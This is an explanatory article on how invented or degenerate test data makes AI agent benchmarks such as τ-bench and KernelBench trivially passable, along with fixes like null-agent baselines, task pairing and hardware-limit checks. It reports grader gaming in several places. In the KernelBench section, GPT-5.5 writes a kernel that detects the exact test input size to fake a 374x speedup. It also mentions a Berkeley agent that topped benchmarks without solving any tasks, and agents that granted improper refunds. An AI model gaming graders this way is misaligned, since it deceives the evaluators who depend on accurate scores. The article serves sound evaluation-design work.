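# When Test Data Makes Agent Evaluations Trivially Easy: Detecting Degenerate Environments and Checking Them Against Real Use

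## How agents are tested, and how test data can make a task trivial

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It might search a mailbox, run code or change a database record. Before a company deploys an agent to real customers, evaluators test it in a simulated setting called the evaluation environment, which contains the files, databases or websites the task requires. Much of this content is invented. For example, a mailbox might contain messages from fictional people about fictional orders.

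The data invented for a test affects what the test can measure. If a mailbox contains only one message, any agent that can open a message will find the right one, so a perfect score is no evidence that the agent could find it among ten thousand.

### The parts of an agent test

Suppose an online shop wants an agent that answers customers' email. An evaluator writes an instruction telling the agent to find the message in which Dana Reyes asks when her kettle will ship, and to answer it. The initial state is everything the environment contains before the agent acts, in this case a mailbox and a table of orders with shipping dates. The agent has tools for searching the mailbox, opening a message, looking up an order and sending a reply. It calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call, until it declares itself finished or runs out of steps. Then a grader, which can be a program, another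 language model or a person, decides whether the agent passed. The score is usually the share of tasks passed.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript (the record of everything the agent wrote and did) from the outcome (the state of the environment at the end). The two can differ, as when a flight-booking agent writes that it has booked the flight but the database contains no reservation.

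In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) write the same parts in symbols for Thinkingbox, their environment for simulated business work. A task is x = (b₀, g, T, U, C), where b₀ is the initial state, g the user's goal, T the tools, U a simulated user who answers the agent's questions, and C a set of hidden checks c₁ to cₘ. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product, so one failed check fails the task. For Dana's email, the checks might be that a reply exists, that it went to Dana, that it gives the right date, and that no other customer received one. A grader that examined only tool calls would miss some of the errors that Li and colleagues worry about, such as making the right call on the wrong customer's record, or sending the user a good message without changing the database.

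*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a real test close to the running example, shows how large that gap can be. It has a mailbox of 65 invented messages, a calendar, contacts, to-do lists and 206 tasks. The best of eight model configurations passed 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error. In one run, the agent had to sort an inbox in a set order. It passed all six automatic checks, then ran out of steps before it finished sorting. Only a language-model judge with a written rubric caught the failure.

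### Why evaluators invent the data

Privacy is the obvious reason to invent test messages instead of using real mailboxes. *TRACE* (2026), a work on tracing an agent's errors to their source, cites confidentiality rules that prevented publication of data from the company system for which its method was developed. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) makes the same point about health care and finance, where law or ethics often restricts access to records, and adds that badly designed synthetic data can still leak facts about real people. EmailBench is a mild case in that its messages are invented, based on themes from the public email archive of the energy company Enron, but it still contains names and addresses that point to real people.

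Invented data also comes with a known right answer. Nobody has marked the correct reply to each message in the shop's real mailbox, and *TRACE* gives the cost of such labelling as a further reason for simulation. Simulation also avoids the risk of harming live systems. *Fara-1.5* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses synthetic environments for tasks that consist of a single irreversible action, such as sending a message. Its developers control the interface, the database and the data in it, so they can write each task's success condition as a statement about the database.

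Cost and repeatability complete the usual list, which also appears in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of agent environments by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026). Two agents tested on a live mailbox on different days face different mail. Thinkingbox restores the same starting state, b₀, before every attempt, so its developers can run each of 507 tasks twenty times under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single attempts, but it passed all twenty attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks.

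A fixture is data that engineers prepare in advance so that a test runs the same way each time. Good fixtures take work. In *SentinelBench*, a test of agents that must wait for an event and then react, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) note that an email client without emails would make a poor simulation. They generated 100 fictitious people and 201 companies, bands and other organisations, and from these a consistent set of 260 emails, along with content for nine other applications. An evaluator short of time can instead type in five emails with the subject line "test". The software runs just as well on this placeholder data, which is filler used in place of real records.

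### Degenerate data

Test data is degenerate when competent and incompetent work get the same result, or when the data removes the task's difficulty. The term comes from mathematics, where a degenerate triangle has all three corners on one line and still formally counts as a triangle but has no area.

To say what such data damages, it helps to have two conditions from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the evaluator wants to measure. Outcome validity holds when the grader gives a pass if, and only if, the agent did the task. Together they form a chain:

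ability ⇔ task done ⇔ passing grade

Each link can break in either direction. An impossible task or an overly strict grader makes good agents fail. Degenerate data mostly causes the opposite error, letting agents pass when they should fail.

**The required end state equals the initial state.** A colleague answered Dana yesterday, so the agent should leave her message alone. The grader compares the mailbox after the run with a reference copy, which is identical to the mailbox before the run. A null agent, one that does nothing or does the same thing every time, passes. Zhu and colleagues found this problem in airline tasks of the benchmark τ-bench and discuss it under both task validity and outcome validity. That seems right, because which kind fails depends on what the task was. If the task was to end with a correct mailbox, the null agent completed it without any ability, so task validity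 fails. If the task was to find out that no reply was due, the null agent didn't complete it but passed anyway, so outcome validity fails.

Tasks of this sort are still useful, because an agent that answers everything is a nuisance. In 20 of SentinelBench's 100 tasks, the awaited event never happens. An agent that only waits until time runs out passes those 20 and fails the other 80.

**The correct output does not depend on the input.** Every order in the table has the same placeholder shipping date, 1 January. An agent that has seen the date once can answer every later customer correctly without looking anything up. It can pass without the ability the task is meant to test, which is a failure of task validity. When the agent's product is a rule or a program, the same problem becomes a failure of outcome validity. For example, if an agent is asked to write a filter that forwards complaints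 to the manager, and the filter is tested only on ten complaints, a filter that wrongly forwards all mail will pass. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues therefore requires randomly generated tests of programs to use inputs that the program is sensitive to.

**There are too few records to expose a mistake.** Suppose each customer in the table has exactly one order. One agent reads Dana's message, notes that she means the kettle, and looks up that order. Another takes the first order under her name. Both send the same reply. If Dana also had an order for a toaster that shipped a week earlier and came first in the table, the second agent would quote the wrong date. With only one order per customer, its reply is correct, so the problem is with task validity. If the shop saves the agent's lookup as a daily query, the test has passed a faulty query, and it lacks outcome validity too.

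**The agent doesn't have to search or tell records apart.** The mailbox holds only Dana's message and two newsletters. The grader works properly and the reply is good, but the agent was asked to find the message and didn't have to search for it. This breaks task validity. Evaluators can fix this by adding distractors, which are records the task does not need, such as a message from another customer called Dana or an older thread about the same kettle. Whether leaving them out is a fault depends on what the evaluator claims to measure, since a mailbox with one message can fairly test whether an agent writes an accurate and polite reply, but not whether it can search.

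**A stub reports success whatever happens.** A stub is a stand-in for a tool that returns a fixed or superficial response without doing the tool's work. Here the sending tool returns "message sent" for any address and any text, and nothing reaches the Sent folder. A grader that counts successful sends will pass an agent that wrote to the wrong Dana, or sent her a blank page. Outcome validity fails. (If the grader looks in the Sent folder instead, every agent fails, which somebody will at least notice.)

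EmailBench is a halfway case. It records an agent's actions in a log, but the agent still sees the original mailbox when it reads its messages again. In the inbox-sorting run, the agent listed the messages again and created the same three folders a second time. Singh and colleagues cannot tell whether poor planning or the unchanged mailbox caused this, so an unresponsive environment may also penalise an agent for checking its own work.

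In 54 of EmailBench's 206 tasks, the agents lacked a tool the task called for, or the task named a user whose mailbox was missing. All eight configurations passed these tasks more often than the other 152, though one would expect pass rates near zero. The best configuration passed 48.1% of the 54 tasks and 28.3% of the rest. The two groups also differ in other ways. For example, a language-model judge alone graded 42.6% of the 54 tasks but 13.2% of the rest, so Singh and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. Even so, when agents do better on tasks for which they lack the tools or data, an evaluator should read those transcripts before trusting the score.

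### Three other faults with the same symptom

A high score without the ability behind it can have other causes, and they call for different repairs.

The agent may be able to read the answer in its test environment. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, call this solution contamination, which means that the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In one example from a NIST background page, agents that had to fix bugs in real software found information about the code's later state in the project's version history. The equivalent in the shop's test would be a file of reference replies left in a folder that the agent can open.

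The model may also have seen the test items in training. Evaluators guard against this by keeping the items secret. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes one such program, which tests models on blind datasets in a sealed environment.

An agent can also score highly by exploiting a gap in the automatic scoring instead of doing what the task intended, which Hamin and Edelman call grader gaming. In 2026, a Berkeley team's agent scored 100%, or close to it, on six of eight well-known benchmarks without solving a single task, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

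In each of these cases, something gives the agent a way around the task. With degenerate data, the task itself is trivial. An agent that answers the only message in the mailbox has followed its instructions, and a reviewer who searches its transcript for cheating will find a short, ordinary, successful run. Hiding the answers, keeping the items secret and sealing off the grader are all worth doing, but they don't fix this problem, because the mailbox still has no second Dana for the agent to distinguish from the first.

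The line between cheating and taking advantage of trivial test data is not perfectly sharp. Hamin and Edelman define cheating broadly, as exploiting any gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. An agent that notices that all the shipping dates are the same and stops looking them up would count as cheating under this definition, but the fix is still to change the dates.

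### Passing without the work, and resembling real use

So far the question has been whether an agent can pass the test without doing the work. A separate question is whether the test resembles deployment, meaning how the shop will actually use the agent. A test can do well on one and badly on the other.

An agent could honestly pass a careful version of the email test and still fail in its first week at work. The test mailbox has 65 messages, with two Danas, three kettle orders and a thread that a colleague has already closed. The null agent scores zero, and the careless agent quotes the wrong date. But the shop's real mailbox holds 40,000 messages in four languages, its customers ask two things at once, and its search tool returns fifty results at a time. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their 65 messages, all in English, do not reproduce the search demands of a working mailbox. Zhu,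 Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, compare agent tests to wind tunnels, where measurements hold under the tested conditions but guarantee nothing under others. In their survey of environments, Li and colleagues find established methods for checking that an environment works correctly, but much less on how to evaluate its diversity, complexity and fidelity.

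Suppose the shop copies its real mailbox and draws 100 messages at random, and for each one the agent must reply if a reply is due. Although this sample closely resembles deployment, 90 of the messages are newsletters, receipts and spam that need no reply, so the null agent, which never replies, scores 90%. An agent that answers nine of the ten real customers correctly but also replies to twelve newsletters scores 87%. The evaluator could draw mostly messages that need a reply, but then the sample would no longer look like the shop's mail. Alternatively, the evaluator could keep the random sample and report the results for the ten customers separately. On those, the null agent scores zero and the other agent scores 90%.

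## τ-bench: airline tasks passed by doing nothing

τ-bench ("tau-bench", for tool, agent and user) is a test of customer-service agents that the company Sierra launched in June 2024. Its airline section has 50 tasks. In 2025, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of them, slightly more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### How the airline test grades an agent

In each task, the agent talks with a customer played by a language model, which follows a private instruction, such as to cancel a trip and ask for a refund. The agent has a policy manual that sets out when the airline may cancel a booking or pay compensation, and tools for looking up and changing records in a database of customers, flights and reservations.

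The developers wrote a list of correct actions for each task. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the agent's final database with the one those actions would produce. Some tasks also require the agent's messages to contain specific text, which the grader checks for by substring matching.

The comparison itself works. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a recorded successful run scored 1 when researchers replayed it through τ-bench's official scoring code. It scored 0 when they corrupted the content of one database change, and also when they replaced the required answer with a wrong one.

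The problem comes from tasks where the agent should change nothing. In the talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu gives the example of a customer who writes, "Cancel and refund my ticket #123", when the ticket is non-refundable. A competent agent finds the reservation, checks the ticket's conditions against the manual and refuses the request, even if the customer pleads for an exception. None of these steps alters a record. The developers' list of correct actions doesn't alter one either, so the target database is the same as the starting one.

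An agent that sends an empty response and stops leaves the same database behind, so it passes too.

### Two trivial agents against GPT-4o

Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks have this form. The GPT-4o agent passed about 35% of the airline tasks. They report the same score for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at high reasoning effort.

A second trivial agent did slightly better by pasting the entire database into its reply. In 2% of the airline tasks, the required text appears word for word in the database, so the pasted reply includes it. Pasting also leaves the database unchanged, so this agent still passes the 38% of tasks that can be passed by doing nothing, for a total of 40%.

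The retail section uses the same kind of grading, but a null agent passes almost none of its tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* counts 5 of 115 retail tasks (4.3%) that a null agent passes, slightly below the 6% that Zhu and colleagues report. GPT-4o passed about 61%. Grading by comparing databases therefore doesn't make a benchmark trivial by itself. The problem in the airline section was that the correct final database was the same as the starting one in more than a third of the tasks.

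GPT-4o was not unusually weak either. Researchers at Princeton University run the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, where 13 of the 26 listed runs scored below 38%. One of them, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, cost $140.28 and scored 32%. That agent may still have completed many bookings that a null agent could not, but the overall score doesn't show whether it did.

### Why repeating the trials doesn't help

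τ-bench's developers wanted to measure reliability as well as ability, so they report a score called pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent would pass in all of k repeated trials. If an agent attempts a task n times and passes c times, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. For example, an agent that passes a task in four of five trials gets C(4, 2) / C(5, 2) = 6/10 for that task at k = 2, and zero at k = 5.

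For most agents, pass^k falls quickly as k rises. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each task on each trial, its expected pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. GPT-4o's score on the retail tasks fell from about 61% at k = 1 to about 25% at k = 8.

A null agent's score doesn't fall as k increases. The agent does the same thing in every trial, so it passes either all n trials of an airline task or none. Each term in the average is therefore 1 or 0 whatever k is, and the score is 38% for one trial or a thousand. Repetition filters out lucky passes, but the null agent's passes don't depend on luck.

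This makes the comparison with real agents worse. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, tested 13 models on the airline tasks, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their average pass^5 was 20.8%, so on the measure meant to reward dependable agents, a null agent would score almost twice as high as the average model. (Faulty tasks held the models down too.)

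### Reporting the two groups of tasks separately

An agent that scores 38% on 50 tasks passes 19 of them. An evaluator who knows which 19 can report their results separately from those of the other 31.

Suppose an agent passes 10 of the 19 tasks where it should leave the records alone and 20 of the 31 that require action. Its overall score is 30/50, or 60%. The separate results are more useful to an airline deciding whether to let the agent issue refunds, because they show that it passes 65% of the tasks that require action but fails nearly half of the others.

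It is tempting to keep a single number and correct it for the free passes. The usual correction for guessing is

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

which gives 0 to an agent at the baseline and 1 to a perfect one. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark of agents that label large datasets, rescales its scores this way. Its baseline comes from fallback answers that carry no information, such as an empty string or a confidence of 0.5.

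On the airline tasks, the correction turns 60% into (0.60 − 0.38) / 0.62, or 35%. This assumes that the agent passed all 19 refusal tasks, as the null agent does, and only 11 of the other 31, when it actually passed 20 of those. The correction fails here because an agent that tries to help can do worse than one that does nothing. Every time it grants a forbidden refund, it fails a task that the null agent passes. The correction makes sense for a multiple-choice exam, where a candidate who doesn't know an answer can guess and will do about as well as chance.

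The table compares the null agent with three invented ones.

| Agent | Passed of the 19 | Passed of the other 31 | Overall | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | 19 | 0 | 38% | 0% |
| The agent above | 10 | 20 | 60% | 35% |
| A cautious agent | 19 | 11 | 60% | 35% |
| An agent that never refuses | 0 | 25 | 50% | 19% |

The second and third agents have the same overall score and the same corrected score, though one gives away refunds and the other fails to make most of the changes customers are entitled to. The last agent scores poorly after the correction, but it is the best of the four at making changes and would be useful for work that never requires a refusal.

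Even when the score is split, an agent can get a perfect result on the 19 tasks through either good judgement or inactivity, so that result is informative only alongside a good result on the other 31. The groups are also small, so passing or failing a single refusal task changes the score on the 19 by about five percentage points.

### Other agents that need no ability

Evaluators can run several simple agents of this kind, each of which exposes a different fault. The null agent, which does nothing, reveals tasks whose target is the initial state and graders that accept an empty answer. An agent that repeats one action reveals tests in which a single response is right too often. In the airline test, it could send every customer the same polite refusal, which would pass most of the tasks that the null agent passes, even if the grader required a reply. An agent that tries to grant every request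 would test whether granting requests is right too often.

An agent that acts at random can help find checks that are too easy when a test has a limited set of moves. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments on a screen, used a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. In an early run, the script passed some checks too easily, so *CogArena* tightened two checks, dropped one and replaced another. It then ran the script ten times on each task, and the script passed no remaining check in half or more of its sessions. But a random agent would have been a poor detector for the airline fault, because sooner or later it would cancel somebody's flight and the database would no longer match the expected state.

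An evaluator can test whether the agent needs part of its input by removing that part and rerunning the airline tasks. If the score barely changes without the policy manual, the tasks don't test knowledge of the policy. Removing the lookup tools would show whether the customer's words alone give away the right decision. They might, because some simulated customers are instructed to keep pressing for an exception. If customers argue mainly when the answer should be no, an agent can learn to refuse anyone who argues, without looking up the reservation.

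Sierra tried the reverse, supplying more input than usual. *𝜏³-Bench*, its announcement of the benchmark's third version, describes banking tasks in which the agent must search 698 documents for the relevant rules. The best model, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of these tasks. When Sierra gave the models exactly the documents they needed, performance rose to only 40%, so finding them was just part of the difficulty.

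A subtler baseline than doing nothing is a solution that is almost right. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a work on generating graders automatically, took the correct actions for 146 airline and banking tasks and either removed one step or changed one value to a neighbouring one. On 33 tasks, the official grader rejected a do-nothing agent but accepted at least one of these faulty solutions, so testing with the do-nothing agent alone would have missed the problem. On those tasks, the grader caught an average of only 53% of the faulty solutions.

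### Keeping refusals in the test

One could simply delete the 19 tasks, but refusing is part of the job. Real customers ask for things they aren't entitled to, and an agent that gives in costs the airline money. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break policy, and used a language model to find the runs where the agent gave way with an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Without refusal tasks, that difference would be invisible. (A null agent, of course, never gives in to anyone.)

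One remedy is to require evidence that the agent looked up the relevant information. For ticket #123, the grader would check the log for a call that opened the right reservation, and perhaps check that the reply gives the correct reason. An empty run would then fail. The grader has to accept other ways of getting the same information, or it will fail good agents that used a different tool. It also won't catch an agent that opens every reservation and then refuses regardless of what it finds.

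Pairing catches that agent too. The evaluator writes a second task with the same customer and message but a refundable ticket, and counts the pair only if the agent passes both tasks. The null agent fails every pair, and so does an agent that always refuses or always pays. An agent that decides by coin toss and carries out its decision correctly passes a quarter of the pairs on one trial and a sixteenth on two trials in a row. Because the messages are identical, an agent can do better only by reading the record. *Learning by Doing* (2026), which tests methods for teaching agents reusable skills, reports a similar all-or-nothing score on another benchmark, AppWorld, where a scenario counts only if the agent passes all three of its variants.

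Pairing seems to me the stronger remedy of the two, though it costs more.

 Each pair needs a second task, with its own record and its own answer key.

A smaller fix is to count runs that crash as failures, as *Learning by Doing* does. If a model provider returns an empty response because of a technical fault, the agent accidentally becomes a null agent and can pass a refusal task. The paper uses τ³-bench, the 2026 version, and reports the share of tasks passed in all four trials, so the pass^k problem still applies.

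### What the repairs fixed

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), the second version, came out in June 2025. It added a telecom section in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must guide the customer's actions as well as take its own. The airline tasks remained, and outside researchers were finding other faults in them.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited the airline and retail tasks in *SABER*, an Amazon paper on preventing serious agent errors, and released a corrected set called τ-bench Verified. Some instructions were ambiguous, such as "pay with the credit card" for a customer with several cards. Some answer keys violated the benchmark's policy. In one airline task, the key included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, though the policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and this customer wanted neither.

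Princeton's leaderboard team now warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults (*Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*). It offers the other 26 as a cleaner test (*Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*). The highest accuracy is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the subset. Kirgis and colleagues did their own audit and flagged 25 tasks, 20 of which Amazon's researchers had also flagged. When those 25 tasks were removed, the average pass^5 of their 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

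These audits mostly looked for tasks that good agents fail. Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks that almost no agent passed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They instructed the language models used for automatic checking to set aside every run that had passed. A search like this will find wrong answer keys but miss tasks that are too easy to pass. Princeton excluded tasks for reasons including wrong keys, ambiguous wording and impossible dates, but not because a null agent passed them.

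Removing faulty tasks can raise the share of tasks a null agent passes. In all nine policy faults that Kirgis and colleagues list, the answer key includes a change the policy forbids, so a null agent fails those tasks. If Princeton's 26-task subset kept all 19 tasks the null agent passes, the agent would score 19/26, or 73%. The true score may be much lower, but reporting it would make the 83.1% easier to interpret.

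Correcting the keys has the same effect. In the certificate task, the corrected solution looks up the customer's details and issues no certificate. An agent that does nothing now leaves the database in the required state, so it passes a task it used to fail, unless the task also requires some text in the reply.

Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026 with corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The corrections, which drew on Amazon's audit and on contributions from Anthropic and others, fix wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the grading. According to EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, there are more than 75 task fixes.

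In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a new run of the null agent. The correct solution to 24 airline tasks changes nothing in the database, and the null agent received full marks on 23 of them. The other task requires the agent to provide information in its messages. Zhang and colleagues call the benchmark τ²-bench, but their 146 tasks include banking, which was added in τ³, so they very probably used the repaired airline tasks. EvalScope counts 97 banking tasks, which would leave 49 airline tasks. If so, the null agent passes 47% of the airline tasks, compared with 38% before the repairs.

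The official grader can already check whether an agent made the expected tool calls, including lookups, but that check does not count towards the score on these 24 tasks.

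## KernelBench: programs whose output ignores the input

KernelBench tests whether AI can write fast programs for graphics processors. Like τ-bench, it contained tasks that took no ability to pass. In some tasks, the correct output was the same for every input, or varied too little for the grader to detect. A program could pass these tasks without reading its input, and skipping the work made it look very fast.

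### How KernelBench scores a program

A kernel is a program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). AI models are built from such operations, so faster kernels let a company run the same model on less hardware. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, published in February 2025 by the AI evaluation organisation METR, puts the savings from optimised kernels at hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more.

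*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write kernels. Its 250 tasks consist of 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete model architectures. Each task gives the agent a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, and the agent must write a faster program with the same outputs. The agent also sees the code that generates the test inputs, so it knows their exact size and how the numbers will be drawn.

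The grader generates five random inputs, runs both programs on each and compares the outputs. Two correct programs can round differently, so the grader allows a small difference, which METR gives as 0.01. It then times both programs. The speedup is the reference program's time divided by the new program's time, and the headline score is

fast_p = (number of tasks where the program is correct and its speedup exceeds p) / (number of tasks)

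With p = 1, this is the share of tasks on which the agent wrote a correct program that beat PyTorch.

The reference program supplies the correct output for any input, so nobody has to write an answer key. But comparing outputs can only expose a wrong program if the test inputs make its output differ from the reference program's.

### How the inputs can empty a task

Softmax is an operation that turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. It replaces each xᵢ with

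softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

One KernelBench pattern took the mean of the softmax outputs. The n outputs add up to 1, so their mean is 1/n whatever the inputs are. For a list of 1,000 numbers, a program that always returns 0.001 is correct without computing any exponentials.

Another pattern was relu(x − 2). The function relu keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the output is zero unless x is greater than 2. If x comes from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), about 97.7% of outputs are zero. If x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every output is zero, and a program that returns only zeros will pass.

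The tolerance can hide what little variation is left. Suppose a task takes the mean of relu(x − 2) over a large set of standard normal numbers. The correct answer is about 0.0085. A program that returns zero is off by less than the tolerance of 0.01, so the grader accepts it.

These cases need different repairs. Returning 1/n correctly solves the softmax task, so the grader should accept it. But the task lacks task validity because it doesn't test whether the agent can write a fast softmax, and new inputs can't fix that. Returning zeros for relu(x − 2) is wrong for an input of 3, so accepting that program is a failure of outcome validity, which inputs from a wider range would fix.

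### METR's filters

METR wanted to use KernelBench to measure how well agents speed up AI code. It first reviewed the tasks and removed those that failed any of three checks on their outputs.

METR removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. Rounding errors are likely to swamp values that small, and a program that returns zero would pass because its output is within the tolerance.

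A seed is the number that starts a random generator, so a new seed gives new inputs. If the correct outputs barely change from seed to seed, a program can store one output and return it every time. Averages over large inputs often have this problem. The mean of the squares of a million standard normal numbers is 1, give or take about 0.0014, so a program that always returns 1 will practically never be off by more than 0.01.

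The inputs and outputs are tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. An output is uniform along an axis if its values don't change along that dimension. For example, if the output is a table of 1,000 identical rows, a program can compute one row and copy it 999 times. METR considered such tasks unrealistically easy to optimise.

The filters removed 45 of the 250 tasks, or 18%, though Stanford's later account gives 43. METR kept some other tasks by changing their data. For some, it varied the model's weights, the numbers that training normally sets, so that a stored output would no longer be right. For some averages and loss functions, it randomised the variance of the inputs. In the example of the squares, doubling every input raises the correct answer from 1 to 4, so a program that always returns 1 fails.

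All three checks examine the reference program's output, so an evaluator can run them before testing any agents. However, METR warned that some of the remaining tasks were probably still flawed in ways it had not noticed. It also said that better weights or inputs could probably repair many of the tasks it removed.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) later built a stricter detector in *KernelBench-Verified*. They ran each reference program with three seeds on each of four versions of its inputs, the originals and the originals multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. If the output stayed the same across seeds in all four versions, they treated the task as algebraically constant. Testing only the original inputs would have raised many false alarms, mostly from large untrained networks with tiny outputs.

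Three of the suite's 250 tasks produced the same output for every input. One of them replaces every positive number with zero and then every negative number with zero, so the output is all zeros. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 simplified the algebra in all three, returned zeros and recorded speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times.

Three such results can distort an average. On the other 97 tasks at that level, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup (the nth root of the product of n speedups) was 0.85, so its programs were slower than PyTorch on average. Adding the three constant tasks would raise the mean to about 0.98, making the programs appear almost as fast as PyTorch.

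### Stanford's revision

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* responds to criticism of KernelBench from METR and others. It repairs individual tasks, changes input sizes, provides more varied inputs and explains how to recognise physically impossible results.

The size mattered because starting a kernel takes a small fixed amount of time. Dozens of the original tasks finished in microseconds, so this startup time could make up most of the measured time. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained a model to write kernels, had the same problem. Stanford's relu task originally took 13 microseconds. If 10 of those were startup time, a kernel that did the actual work twice as fast would finish in 11.5 microseconds, a measured speedup of only 1.13. Stanford enlarged the task until it took 6.97 milliseconds, and aimed for 1 to 15 milliseconds on every task in the first two levels.

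Stanford added a function that can draw inputs from several distributions, including ones with only positive numbers and ones with more extreme values. But the evaluator has to switch it on, and the default inputs can leave much of a program's behavior untested. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested in May 2026, all inputs for the relu task were between 0 and 1. Relu leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the correct output was the input itself. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether the input had exactly the size used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The grader recorded a speedup of 374. For any other size, the program ran a proper relu kernel, so changing only the size of the test input wouldn't have caught the problem, but multiplying the inputs by −1 did.

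The third change was a way to check a result against the limits of the hardware. Stanford's example is the product of two 4096 by 4096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 GPU, with each number stored in two bytes:

- **Arithmetic.** The product takes about 2 × 4096³ operations, or 137 billion. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- **Memory.** The GPU must read two matrices and write one, which is 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, or about 100 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes a second, this takes at least 0.03 milliseconds.

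The two can overlap, so the larger figure is the lower limit on runtime. A kernel timed at less than about 0.138 milliseconds can't have done the full calculation. Real kernels never use the hardware perfectly, so even a time close to the limit is worth checking.

The same arithmetic shows that GPT-5.5's relu program can't be processing the whole input. The test input holds about 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, and a kernel that processes them all has to read and write 12.9 billion bytes in total. Zhang and colleagues used the H200, a GPU that moves 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For such a kernel to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take at least a second. Stanford measured about 7 milliseconds for its enlarged relu task on the slower H100.

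A limit check does not test whether the output is right, and a program that skips only part of the work can stay above the limit. The check is most useful for catching extreme shortcuts, including correct ones, such as returning 1/n, that no comparison of outputs could catch.

### Tasks that are both degenerate and realistic

METR and Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab disagreed about how to handle aggressive reductions, operations that reduce a large tensor to a few numbers. METR's filters tended to remove them because their outputs hardly varied. The Stanford lab kept reductions and redundant operations where they reflected standard practice, as in image classifiers, or exposed unusual cases worth testing. It replaced a task only if it could not find a way to repair it.

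Both had a point. A loss function, which measures a model's error during training, does average over many numbers, and its result changes as the model improves. The operation is therefore realistic, but the benchmark's data make it degenerate because the inputs are random noise and the average comes out nearly the same every time. Randomising the variance, as METR did for some tasks, fixes this without changing the operation, which is better than deleting the task or leaving it alone.

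Other tasks could not be defended as realistic. One sequence of operations averaged all the values and then applied softmax to the single resulting number, which always gives 1. Stanford put the operations in a more sensible order.

Redundant work in real code is harder to judge. If a company's model computes something that always cancels out, an engineer who notices and deletes it has helped the company, and an agent that does the same deserves some credit. Zhang and colleagues kept tasks only if the output still depended on the input. They excluded the three constant tasks but kept three others in which algebra allowed speedups of more than 10 times, because the shortened programs still had to compute something. This rule is reasonable for a test of kernel writing, but it keeps some tasks where spotting a simplification matters more than knowing how to program a GPU. An evaluator could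 report those separately.

### Wrong programs that pass

Even when a task's output depends on its input, KernelBench's five random inputs of one size may not reveal a mistake. Zhu and colleagues, whose checklist exposed τ-bench's null agent, tested this on KernelBench's single-operation tasks. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini three generated kernels for each task and asked it to look for flaws and write tests that would reveal them. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on a large published collection of AI-written kernels. The share of correct kernels was 31 percentage points lower than KernelBench's own test had indicated.

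Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to edge cases and to sizes and memory layouts that KernelBench never varied. For example, one kernel read uninitialized memory whenever it used more threads than there were numbers to process. They list inputs that don't affect the output as a separate fault, so the 31 points don't measure how much constant outputs inflated the scores.

How serious the gap is depends on the agent's task. KernelBench specifies the exact input size, and fixing the size in advance is a normal way to make a kernel fast, so Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the sizes unchanged. A kernel that fails on another size may still satisfy the task as set, but anyone who copies it into a program whose input sizes vary will get wrong results.

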